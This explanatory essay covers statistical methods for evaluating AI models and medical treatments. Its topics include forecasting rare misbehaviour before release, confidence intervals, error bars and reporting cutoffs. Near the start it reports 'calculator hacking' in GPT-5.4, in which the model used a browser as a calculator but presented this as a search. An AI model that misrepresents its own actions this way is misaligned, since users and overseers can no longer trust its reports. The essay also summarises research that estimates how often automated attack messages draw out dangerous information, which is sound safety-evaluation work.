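A median doesn't show how large the worst errors are. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release. The company takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. A grader counts the replies that contain each kind of misbehaviour, and the company bases its forecasts on those rates. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. But OpenAI says errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger.

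*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted and real rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. A developer who knew only the median error would have been quite unprepared for this. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

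The forecasts were also no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where accuracy mattered more.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that people use language models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release. A behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000 messages, but a service that handles a billion messages a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily.

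### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate such risks from a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's replies to the same message vary, so a message that gets a safe reply once may later get a harmful one. They call the chance of a harmful reply the message's elicitation probability. (Bloom's elicitation rate is instead a share of conversations.) Even if every reply in a test is safe, some messages have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the riskiest messages can indicate the risks in a larger set.

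The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test message, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of messages with a score above ψ.
3. Extend the line to the share of interest. The riskiest of n messages should have a score of about −(ln n + b)/a.

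The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is a straight line on this scale.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest message in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 1,000.

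| Number of messages | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | As a power of ten | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | −3 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 | −2.25 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | −1.69 | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in messages. None of the test messages would be likely to produce a harmful reply on a single attempt, but among 100,000 messages there should be one that does so about 2% of the time.

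Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using up to 100,000 automatically written messages designed to obtain dangerous information. When they used 900 messages to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The share was 72% across all the test sizes, some as small as 100 messages.

The remaining forecasts could be very wrong. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by an average of at least 3.4, a factor of about 2,500. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, where even a huge ratio makes little practical difference. The average absolute error was less than 0.02.

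Jones and colleagues compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a "log-normal" method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The log-normal method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. When forecasting how many messages would have an elicitation probability above a set level, it had an average error of 3.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.8. Most messages are in the middle of the distribution, and a curve that fits them well can be badly wrong about the extremes.

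The forecasts depend on only ten data points, so they can change a lot with the choice of test messages. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of messages as the evaluators did, which is unlikely if some users adapt their attacks to the model. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text because that takes little computation, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled actual replies, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

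### Estimating rare events directly

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of forecasting from estimating the probability of a particular rare event. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling for the second task in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample its replies, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model, but it requires access to the model's internals. They also found that sampling more replies to each message can change which of two models looks safer.

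In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives rare, extreme replies, using only the replies themselves. They find the severity that a fixed share of prompts exceeds, generate variations on those prompts, and repeat the process with the worst of the new replies. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, passing three stages corresponds to a probability of one in 1,000. They used as few as 200 replies to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers.

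That probability applies only to the test prompts, which Eshra and colleagues build from random combinations of tokens. The estimates varied substantially when they generated the prompts differently. They therefore present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often real users would encounter the behaviour.

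## Which confidence interval should go with the number?

The method for calculating a confidence interval depends on whether the number is a mean, a median or the share of conversations above a cutoff. A comparison between two models needs an interval for the difference between them rather than a separate interval for each. The calculation also has to account for any test questions that are related. Most papers that introduce AI benchmarks give no interval, and many of the reported intervals are too narrow.

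### What the 95% refers to

Six of Model A's 20 conversations scored 7 or higher, and a good 95% interval for that 30% share runs from 15% to 52%. The 95% describes the method, not this particular interval. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the method's intervals would contain the true value. Statisticians call this percentage the method's coverage. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that a good method first needs the right coverage and should then give intervals as narrow as possible.

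The chance that a particular confidence interval contains the true rate depends partly on what people knew before the test. A 95% interval of 15% to 52% therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is in that range. The Psychonomic Society's *The 95% Stepford Interval* describes this reading as natural, intuitive and false. Suppose earlier versions of Model A led the evaluators to expect a rate of about 5%, and they give that expectation as much weight as 20 conversations. Combining it with the new results gives a range of roughly 8% to 31%.

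This kind of range is a Bayesian credible interval, which does have a 95% chance of containing the true rate if the starting assumption is right. If the evaluators instead assume at the start that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the credible interval is 15% to 52%, the same as the confidence interval. The misreading therefore does little harm when nobody knew much beforehand. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, considers the distinction largely irrelevant to practical decisions.

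It is a more serious mistake to read the interval as the range in which 95% of conversations, or the results of 95% of repeat tests, would fall. A repeat test varies by chance as much as the first, so when results follow a bell curve, its result lands inside the first test's 95% interval only about 83% of the time.

### Intervals for the two models

| Summary | Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
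| Share at 7 or above | Wilson | 30% (15% to 52%) | 15% (5% to 36%) |
| Median | Order statistics | 2 (1 to 7) | 5.5 (5 to 6) |
| Mean | t interval | 3.7 (2.2 to 5.2) | 5.35 (4.7 to 6.0) |
| 90th percentile | Bootstrap | 8 (3 to 10) | 7 (6 to 8) |

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed share. If the true rate is p, the observed share in n conversations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A rate belongs in the interval if the observed share is within 1.96 of these standard errors of it. For example, if Model B's true rate were 36%, the standard error would be 10.7 percentage points, and the observed 15% would be just under two standard errors too low. So 36% is about the highest rate in the interval. Solving for both ends gives

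$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed share and z is 1.96.

Finding a confidence interval for a median requires only sorting the scores. With 20 scores, the interval runs from the 6th lowest to the 15th lowest. The true median can lie above the 15th score only if at least 15 of the 20 conversations scored below it. Each conversation has a 50% chance of scoring below the true median, so the probability is the same as getting 15 or more heads in 20 coin tosses, which is 2.1%. The chance of missing on the other side is the same, so the interval covers the true median 95.9% of the time. Coverage can be higher on a scale with many ties. An interval from the 7th score to the 14th would lower the coverage to 88%.

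Model A's 6th and 15th scores are 1 and 7. Its median of 2 is very uncertain, because a few more conversations in the upper clump would move it across the gap. Model B's 6th and 15th scores are 5 and 6, so its median of 5.5 is much more certain. The medians alone don't show this difference.

The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. The interval extends 2.09 standard errors on each side of the mean. This multiplier comes from the t distribution and is slightly larger than 1.96 because the evaluators estimate the standard deviation from only 20 scores.

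The bootstrap is useful for summaries that have no simple formula for a confidence interval. For the 90th percentile, an analyst finds the 18th lowest score in each resample and uses the range of the middle 95% of those scores as the interval. The same procedure works for the interquartile mean or a ratio. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that the bootstrap is unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions, where a formula gives the same answer.

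### Where the usual formula fails

Most AI reports that give an interval for a share use a simpler formula than Wilson's:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The normal-approximation interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For Model B, it gives −1% to 31%. The rate cannot be negative, and it cannot be zero because three conversations scored 7 or higher. The simple bootstrap's range of 0% to 30% also includes zero.

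The formula estimates chance variation from the observed share, so when a test happens to include too few cases, the interval is too narrow as well as too low. If the count is zero, the interval shrinks to a single point. If Model B's true rate is 15%, the formula's interval contains that rate in only 82% of 20-conversation tests, while Wilson's contains it in 98%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated tests to measure the problem. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. With fewer questions, both that interval and the bootstrap did much worse. Wilson intervals and Bayesian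 credible intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every size.

They found the same weakness in real results. On a test of tool use with 20 questions, the usual formula gave some models intervals that extended below 0% or above 100%, and others intervals with no width.

For a single share, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson method always has at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are wider than necessary. For Model A, it gives 12% to 54%.

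The main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method because its success rates were spread evenly, as the method assumes. The researchers therefore also tried cases in which models mostly did well or mostly did badly. The Bayesian intervals' coverage got worse but was generally still at least as good as the usual formula's. The Wilson interval doesn't assume any particular spread of success rates, so its good results are more convincing for safety tests, where most true rates are probably close to zero.

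Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't set a minimum number of questions for using the usual formula safely, because it depends on the data, though their title suggests a few hundred. Wilson intervals take no more effort and are just as good for large tests, so an evaluator has little reason to use the usual formula for a pass rate.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle a comparison

The 95% interval for the difference between the two means in the table above is 0.1 to 3.2 points, which excludes zero. The intervals for the separate means overlap, since Model A's ends at 5.2 and Model B's begins at 4.7, so a reader who saw only those might conclude that the difference could easily be chance.

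The two results are consistent because both estimates are unlikely to be badly wrong in the directions that would close the gap. If the tests are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

which is always smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. With two equal standard errors, a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level once it reaches 2.8 of them, but the intervals stop overlapping only at 3.9. Two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a P-value of about 0.006, as Arawjo also notes. For touching intervals to correspond to 0.05, they would have to be 83% intervals.

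For the share of conversations at 7 or above, an interval for the difference built from the two Wilson intervals runs from −11 to +39 percentage points, so the test does not show whether Model A's rate of severe cases is higher than Model B's. Evaluators can also report the probability that it is higher. Treating all rates as equally likely beforehand, as Bowyer and colleagues suggest, gives a probability of 86%. This is more informative than "not significant", but it depends on the starting assumption.

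### When both models answer the same questions

Two models often find the same questions hard. If both answer the same set, part of the chance variation affects them equally and cancels out in the difference. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. In terms of the two models' separate standard errors, this gives

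$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where r is the correlation between their scores. In Miller's invented example, two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics questions, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Ignoring the pairing would give the 2.5-point difference a standard error of 1.0. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls to 0.7, and the interval is 1.2 to 3.8 points. The gain costs nothing, because the evaluators already have the scores for each question.

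The paired method needs care on small tests. Suppose Models A and B had faced the same 20 scenarios, and Model B's three severe cases came from scenarios in which Model A's behaviour was also severe. The models' verdicts would then differ on only three scenarios. If each model were equally likely to be the worse one, the same model would be worse in all three a quarter of the time. That is weak evidence of a difference, but the paired formula narrows the interval for the 15-point difference to −1 to +31, which almost excludes zero. This is the same failure of the bell-curve approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues found that paired intervals based on it had poor coverage in small simulated tests.

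Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here ω² measures how much the gap between the models' chances of success varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary, and K is the number of times each model answers it. The two z values add up to 2.8 for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

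With Miller's illustrative values (ω² = 1/9 and σ² = 1/6), detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,900 questions if each model answers once, and about 1,260 if each answers ten times. Repeated answers reduce the noise within questions, but they can't bring the number of questions needed below 969. An analyst who treats ten answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent results will get an interval that is much too narrow.

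### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks contain related questions, such as several about one passage of text or one question translated into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} d_c^2}$$

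Here n is the number of questions. To get d for a group c, the analyst subtracts the overall average from each score in the group and adds up the differences. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the differences add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
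|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, the correct interval, which accounts for how questions are grouped, is three times as wide as the ordinary one, so the 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, grouping hardly changes the interval. An evaluator can't predict the effect from the number of questions per group and has to calculate it.

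The bootstrap can handle groups too, by resampling whole groups instead of single questions. But both methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers in a template. Each simulated test gave a small language model 100 problems drawn from a varying number of templates.

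| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary 95% interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide even as the score's real variation more than tripled. With only ten templates, it missed the true score about half the time, and resampling whole templates recovered most of the lost coverage. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real programming tasks, Qiu drew 40 tasks from two software projects, and the interval from resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time. With one project, coverage was zero because a single project gives no information about how projects differ.

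Qiu's solution is to estimate the similarity within groups from earlier results. If each group has m questions and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups, the ordinary standard error should be multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ten problems per template and an estimated ρ of 0.74, the factor is 2.8. The widened intervals had coverage of 93% to 98% on the tests with few templates, but coverage was as low as 76% when Qiu scored the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right.

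This matters for safety tests that build many conversations from a few scenarios, as Bloom can. Writing more scenarios usually improves the estimate more than adding variations of the existing ones. If a developer has already run a similar test on earlier models, they can use those results to estimate how large the correction should be.

### Which questions the interval is about

An interval also depends on what the score is meant to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST, the US standards agency, released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

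Suppose a model always gives the same answers to a set of 200 questions and gets 150 right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 75%, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain because another 200 questions of the same kind might have been easier or harder. The 95% Wilson interval for generalized accuracy is 69% to 80%.

Generalized accuracy therefore has the wider interval, and NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Applying the ordinary formula to benchmark accuracy gives intervals that are too wide. NIST also tested a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

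The method can also separate inconsistency in a model's answers from differences in difficulty between questions. The models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. Their answers to each question tended to be more consistent on the table problems, which varied more in difficulty than the logic problems did. Asking each question again would therefore add more information about the logic problems, while writing new questions would help more with the table problems.

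Most readers want to know about generalized accuracy, because people use models for more than answering benchmark questions. But developers' charts don't always make clear which quantity their error bars describe. Arawjo quotes an Anthropic label that gives only the method, "bootstrap sampling within problems". Resampling attempts within each problem keeps the set of problems fixed, so bars calculated this way would describe benchmark accuracy and be too narrow for claims about similar problems.

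Even an interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the questions are like a random sample from the wider population. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items. Another 12.3% used only readily available data. For those benchmarks, it is hard to say which population the interval describes.

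### How often reports give an interval

The same review, by Bean and colleagues, found that only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It covered conference papers from 2018 to 2024, so the share may have risen since. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 research survey, still describes adoption as uneven.

Intervals have been even rarer in medical imaging. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours in scans) from a leading 2023 conference. Only one gave a confidence interval, and 54.8% reported no measure of variability, yet 83.3% claimed to outperform the best existing methods. Among papers from the same conference that reported any uncertainty, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025) found that 12% of those on classifying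 images and 1% of those on segmentation gave confidence intervals. According to André and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies seeking approval for medical devices that use AI to provide these intervals.

Christodoulou and colleagues reconstructed the missing intervals for 77 of the papers by using the average score to estimate the spread of scores. The typical interval was 0.03 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, three times the typical gap between the best and second-best methods. In 64.9% of the papers, the second-best method's average fell within the best method's interval.

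That is a good reason to doubt many of the claims, but it doesn't prove that the improvements were due to chance. Competing methods usually process the same scans, so a paired comparison could detect a difference much smaller than the width of either interval. The researchers acknowledge that whether a reported average is trustworthy is a separate question from whether one method beats another. Readers can't answer the second question without scores for each scan.

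### How readers misread error bars

Some charts show one standard error on each side of the estimate, a range that covers the true value only about 68% of the time. Others show a 95% interval, which is about twice as long. Readers can't tell which one they are looking at unless the chart labels it. Arawjo found that AI developers mostly plot standard errors, often without labelling them, and that METR was a rare exception in using 95% intervals.

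In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust a figure until two averages with error bars were only just significantly different. The 473 responses suggested that many didn't adequately distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals, or appreciate that the answer depends on whether the averages come from separate groups or from repeated measurements of the same people. AI evaluators face the same issue when two models answer the same questions.

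A correctly labelled interval can still mislead people about the size of an effect. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) recruited over 2,000 people for an imaginary game in which the player who slides a boulder further wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Players could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. The standard deviation of individual slides was about 15 metres, so the special boulder raised the chance of winning only from 50% to about 57%.

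Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the averages, which extended about 1 metre on each side because the averages came from 1,000 slides. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which contain 95% of individual slides and extended about 30 metres on each side. Participants who saw confidence intervals were willing to pay more for the special boulder and overestimated how much it would help. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues later found that even experts confuse the precision of an average with the predictability of individual results.

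The same confusion could easily arise with AI results. If evaluators held 2,000 conversations with Model B and the scores kept the same spread, the interval for its mean would shrink to about 5.3–5.4, but individual conversations would still score anywhere from 3 to 8. A report on what users will experience should therefore show the spread of scores as well as the interval for the average.

Arawjo proposes replacing error bars with graded ones, to stop readers from treating values just inside a bar as possible and values just outside it as ruled out. The 95% interval is a solid block, and the colour fades through the 99% interval and almost disappears at the 99.9% interval. For Model A's share of severe cases, the block would run from 15% to 52% and fade out towards 9% and 65%. For Model B, it would run from 5% to 36% and fade out towards 3% and 52%.

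The idea builds on 2014 experiments by Correll and Gleicher, in which people drew more accurate conclusions from fading bars than from ordinary ones. Arawjo's version calculates the fade differently, to suit small AI tests, so the older results support it only indirectly. It also keeps a solid block with an edge at 95%. But it takes no more space than an ordinary bar, and at worst a reader will see it as a normal 95% interval.

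### Errors that an interval leaves out

A confidence interval for the share of scores above a cutoff doesn't account for the choice of cutoff. With 2,000 conversations per model and the same score distributions, Model B's share would be 17 to 23 percentage points higher at a cutoff of 6, and Model A's would be 12 to 18 points higher at a cutoff of 7. The ranking would still depend on the cutoff, even though both intervals would be narrow and correct.

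A confidence interval also doesn't include errors that affect every result in the same way. If a grader scores each of Model B's conversations one point too high, ten of the 20 reach 7 and the Wilson interval is 30% to 70%, which excludes the 15% that a correct grader would have found. With 2,000 conversations, the interval would narrow to 48% to 52%, and the evaluator would be more confident in the wrong answer. Unrepresentative tasks have the same effect. The remedy is to check the grader's scores against human scores and the tasks against real use.

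Finally, people can turn an interval into another cutoff by asking only whether it includes zero. The interval for the difference between the two models' means starts at 0.09, so the difference is statistically significant. If the grader had given one of Model A's 3s a 5 instead, the interval would have started just below zero and the difference would not have been significant, even though the evidence would have been practically the same. Comparing the whole interval with the smallest difference that would matter in practice is more useful. If that difference is one point, an interval of 0.1 to 3.2 means that Model B could be worse by a trivial amount or a large one, and the evaluators need more conversations to find out which.

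## When is a cutoff the right thing to report?

Counting results above a cutoff is the right summary when something important changes at that value, such as whether a patient has surgery or whether a filter blocks a chatbot's reply. It can also make results easier to understand when very few of them are close to the average. In either case, a report can also say how far results went beyond the cutoff, which restores much of the information lost in a plain count.

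### Why a share can be clearer than an average

In an early blog post, the charity evaluator GiveWell said it could hardly think of a case where averages were the right way to describe people. It preferred measures such as the share of students who graduate within four years or the share of families earning $20,000 a year or less, which it called "2000x as meaningful".

The post doesn't argue the point, but there is a good argument for it. A share refers to actual people or results, while an average may not resemble any of them. In acute pain, for example, some patients get nearly complete relief from a drug and others almost none, and few get an average amount. Similarly, Model A's mean score is 3.7, but none of its conversations scored 4, 5 or 6. The 30% that scored 7 or higher are six actual conversations.

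The Shanker Institute's *The Great Proficiency Debate* accepts the share of proficient pupils for purposes such as comparing groups of pupils in a single year, directing money or tutoring to schools with many low scorers, and helping parents choose a school. It rejects the measure for judging how well a school teaches, because pupils start at different levels. It also rejects it for tracking trends or gaps when average scores are available.

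Peacock, Lo and Sauzet (2015), in *Making core outcomes more clinically meaningful*, argue that the share of patients at high risk is easier to interpret than a difference in means, but that a trial designed around such a share needs more patients. Peacock, Sauzet and Kerry (2011), in *Making continuous outcomes meaningful to clinicians*, looked for a way to report shares while keeping the P-value from a comparison of means. One approach is to analyse the full scores, fit a normal curve to each group, and use the curve to calculate the share beyond the cutoff.

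This works only if the curve fits the scores. Normal curves with the means and standard deviations of Models A and B put about 19% of each model's conversations at 7 or above (counting from 6.5, because scores are whole numbers). The real shares are 30% for Model A and 15% for Model B, so the method would hide a twofold difference.

### What a responder count can't show

Medical researchers often use a cutoff in what they call a responder analysis. They choose an amount of improvement, call each patient who reaches it a responder, and compare the shares of responders in the treated and untreated groups. One diet trial, for example, counted people who lost at least 5% of their body weight. Lewis (2004) defended such yes/no splits in *In defence of the dichotomy*, and the US Food and Drug Administration endorsed responder analysis in draft guidance. The usual argument is that a large trial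 can detect an average improvement too small to matter, so researchers should count the patients who improved enough to matter.

Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, replied that the count has the same weakness. The statistical test shows only whether the two shares differ, so in a big enough trial 30.5% would be significantly higher than 30%. They recommend testing the full measurements first, then using the difference in means and the response rates at several cutoffs to judge whether the effect matters.

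The word "responder" also suggests that the treatment caused the improvement. If 30% of patients reach the cutoff on the drug and 30% on a placebo, the drug probably helped nobody, yet the analysis counts 30% of the treated patients as responders. *Disappointing dichotomies* (Senn, 2003) pointed out that even if every patient benefited equally, measurement error would put some above the cutoff and others below it.

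A review of paracetamol for tension headaches shows how this can mislead people. Two hours after treatment, 59 in 100 people who took paracetamol had no pain or only mild pain, compared with 49 in 100 who took a placebo. The reviewers concluded that only 10% of people had benefited. Senn (2016), in *Painful dichotomies*, showed that the figures also fit a model in which paracetamol helps everyone. In this model, the share of headaches that have ended by time t is

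$$1 - e^{-t/m}$$

where m is the average duration, 2.97 hours with the placebo and 2.24 hours with paracetamol. Every headache could be about a quarter shorter, which saves about 45 minutes on average. The same model gives the difference at other times.

| Hours after treatment | Relief with placebo | Relief with paracetamol | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 36% | 7 |
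| 2 | 49% | 59% | 10 |
| 4 | 74% | 83% | 9 |
| 8 | 93% | 97% | 4 |

Someone who interpreted the difference as the share of people who benefited would estimate that share at 4% to 10%, depending on when the researchers asked. Senn considers the model almost certainly too simple, but the review's data can't rule it out.

An average can also hide who benefits. In a comment on Senn's post, Sander Greenland recalled data from his dissertation in which a treatment had no effect on average, even though it moderately harmed about three quarters of the patients and greatly helped the rest.

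Researchers have to treat the same people more than once to find out who benefits. Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, imagined 1,000 patients who each try a treatment for erectile dysfunction once, and it works for 700 of them. That result could mean the treatment works every time for 70% of patients, or 70% of the time for every patient. Senn recommends giving each patient both the drug and a placebo several times, in random order. AI evaluators can do this more easily, because they can run the same scenario as often as they like with two versions of a model.

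They can also make the same mistake as the headache reviewers. Suppose a developer reverses the update that made all of Model B's conversations one point worse. The share at 7 or above falls from 50% to 15%, and the developer might announce that the fix helped in 35% of conversations, when it helped in all of them. The two shares still accurately describe how often severe behaviour occurred before and after the fix.

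### When consequences change at a value

The strongest case for a cutoff comes from decisions. Suppose every result below a cutoff c does an amount of harm L, and every result at or above it does a larger amount H. Then

$$\text{average harm} = L + (H - L) \times \text{share at or above } c.$$

When harm depends only on whether a score reaches the cutoff, the share of scores at or above it is the only fact about the scores needed to calculate the average harm. For example, if a filter blocks every reply that scores 7 or higher, a developer can use the share at 7 or above to forecast how many replies it will block, because a reply that scores 10 is blocked just like one that scores 7.

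Snapinn and Jiang accept response rates for this reason when a test value determines whether a patient goes into hospital or has surgery. They add that researchers could instead count the admissions or operations. Most medical cutoffs have a weaker basis. With a 5% cutoff for weight loss, a patient who loses 5.1% counts as a responder and one who loses 4.9% does not, although their results hardly differ. A patient who loses 20% is counted the same way as the one who loses 5.1%, despite a very different result.

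Even a natural yes/no outcome can depend on an arbitrary choice. Senn notes that whether lung cancer patients are alive at the end of a trial depends on how long the trial lasts, so it is often better to analyse how long they lived. Blood pressure matters mainly because it predicts strokes and other damage, and the full reading predicts them better than a label of "high" or "normal".

Medical AI often informs decisions. For example, a doctor might order a biopsy if a model's estimate of a patient's probability of cancer is above some cutoff. Developers commonly summarise a model's performance by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC combines performance at every possible cutoff, including those no doctor would use. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, 2026) argues that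 developers should report performance over the range of cutoffs that make clinical sense. It also criticises using 50% as the default cutoff, since this rarely reflects how doctors weigh missed cases against false alarms.

One measure they recommend is net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{ill patients found}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here n is the number of patients and t is the probability at which the doctor would act. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the probability of cancer is 10% is treating one cancer found as worth nine unnecessary biopsies, or 19 if the doctor acts at 5%. Suppose two models assess 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer.

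| Cutoff | Model X: cancers found, false alarms | Model X: net benefit per 1,000 | Model Y: cancers found, false alarms | Model Y: net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95, 400 | 73.9 | 84, 250 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 90, 300 | 56.7 | 80, 150 | 63.3 |

Model X is better for doctors who would act at 5%, and Model Y for those who would act at 10%. A single AUC for each model would give both groups the same ranking, while results across the whole range of cutoffs would let each group choose the model that suits it.

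Cabitza and colleagues argue in an editorial that reporting a range leads to better decisions, but they present no new evidence. The method also requires accurate probabilities. If only 2% of the patients to whom a model assigns a 10% risk of cancer have it, a doctor who uses a 10% cutoff will order far too many biopsies. Cabitza and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the probabilities are accurate near the cutoffs that matter.

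*Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* (2026), a case study of a coronary care unit, defends cutoffs for data sets with few outcome events. A model that uses the full measurements may be unstable on such data, so cutoffs chosen beforehand for clinical reasons can be a sensible compromise. This argument is about the measurements that go into a prediction, so it gives little support to using a cutoff to report results.

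### Four tests for a cutoff

A cutoff is easiest to defend if it passes four tests:

1. The reason for choosing it comes from outside the data.
2. The evaluators fixed it before they saw the results.
3. The consequences really change at that value.
4. The conclusion stays the same at nearby values.

*Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* (2026) proposes reserving responder analysis for cutoffs with a clinical, biological or analytical justification, a standard much like the first and third tests. But that justification may not hold for everyone. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* (2025) argues that no single cutoff for meaningful change is likely to suit all Alzheimer's patients, because estimates of the cutoff vary with disease severity and study length.

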